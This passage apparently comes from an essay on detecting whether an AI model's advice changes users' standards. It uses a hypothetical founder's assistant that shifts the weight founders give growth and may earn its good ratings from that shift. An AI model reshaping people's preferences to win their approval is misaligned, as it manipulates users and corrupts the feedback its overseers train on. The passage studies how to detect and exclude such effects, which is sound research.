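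But this trial would have missed several kinds of influence. The control group also talked to GPT-4o, so any effect common to all conversations with it would cancel out. The researchers measured how people felt, not what they wanted from advice, so they would not have seen a change in people's standards. People also reported their own behaviour and well-being, and someone whose standards had changed might report feeling better for that reason alone.

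One conversation may also be too little to show an effect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found no effect on emotional or social health after a single conversation, whatever the topic. After a month of sessions, people who discussed politics had slightly better emotional health than people who had only one conversation, while those who discussed emotional matters showed no such gain.

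### Deciding which later ratings to use

A developer could apply these checks to the founder's assistant by randomly assigning founders to use a corrected assistant, an uncorrected one or none for three months. Suppose all three groups start by giving growth an average weight of 30 out of 100. At the end, the average is 34 without an assistant, 41 with the uncorrected one and 58 with the corrected one. The corrected assistant also gets the best ratings on reflection. But it has raised the weight founders give growth by about 24 points compared with no assistant, and its good ratings may come from that shift.

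The developer should then find out what caused the shift. Founders can list the facts that changed their minds, and outsiders can check those facts. The developer can also show founders the best case for their original view and ask again a month later. The shift looks more like learning if the facts are true, the founders still hold the new view, and they had said in advance that they would welcome such a change. If many founders return to their original view after hearing the case for it, the developer shouldn't train on their earlier approval.

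While the cause remains unclear, the developer can limit training to comparisons that have the same result under the founder's original and later standards. If a frank review ranks above a flattering one under both, the label is safe to use. The choice between advice A and advice B should stay unlabelled because the two standards rank them differently. This rule will exclude some cases in which founders really learned something, such as the customer interviews, so the developer should keep those records and investigate them separately.
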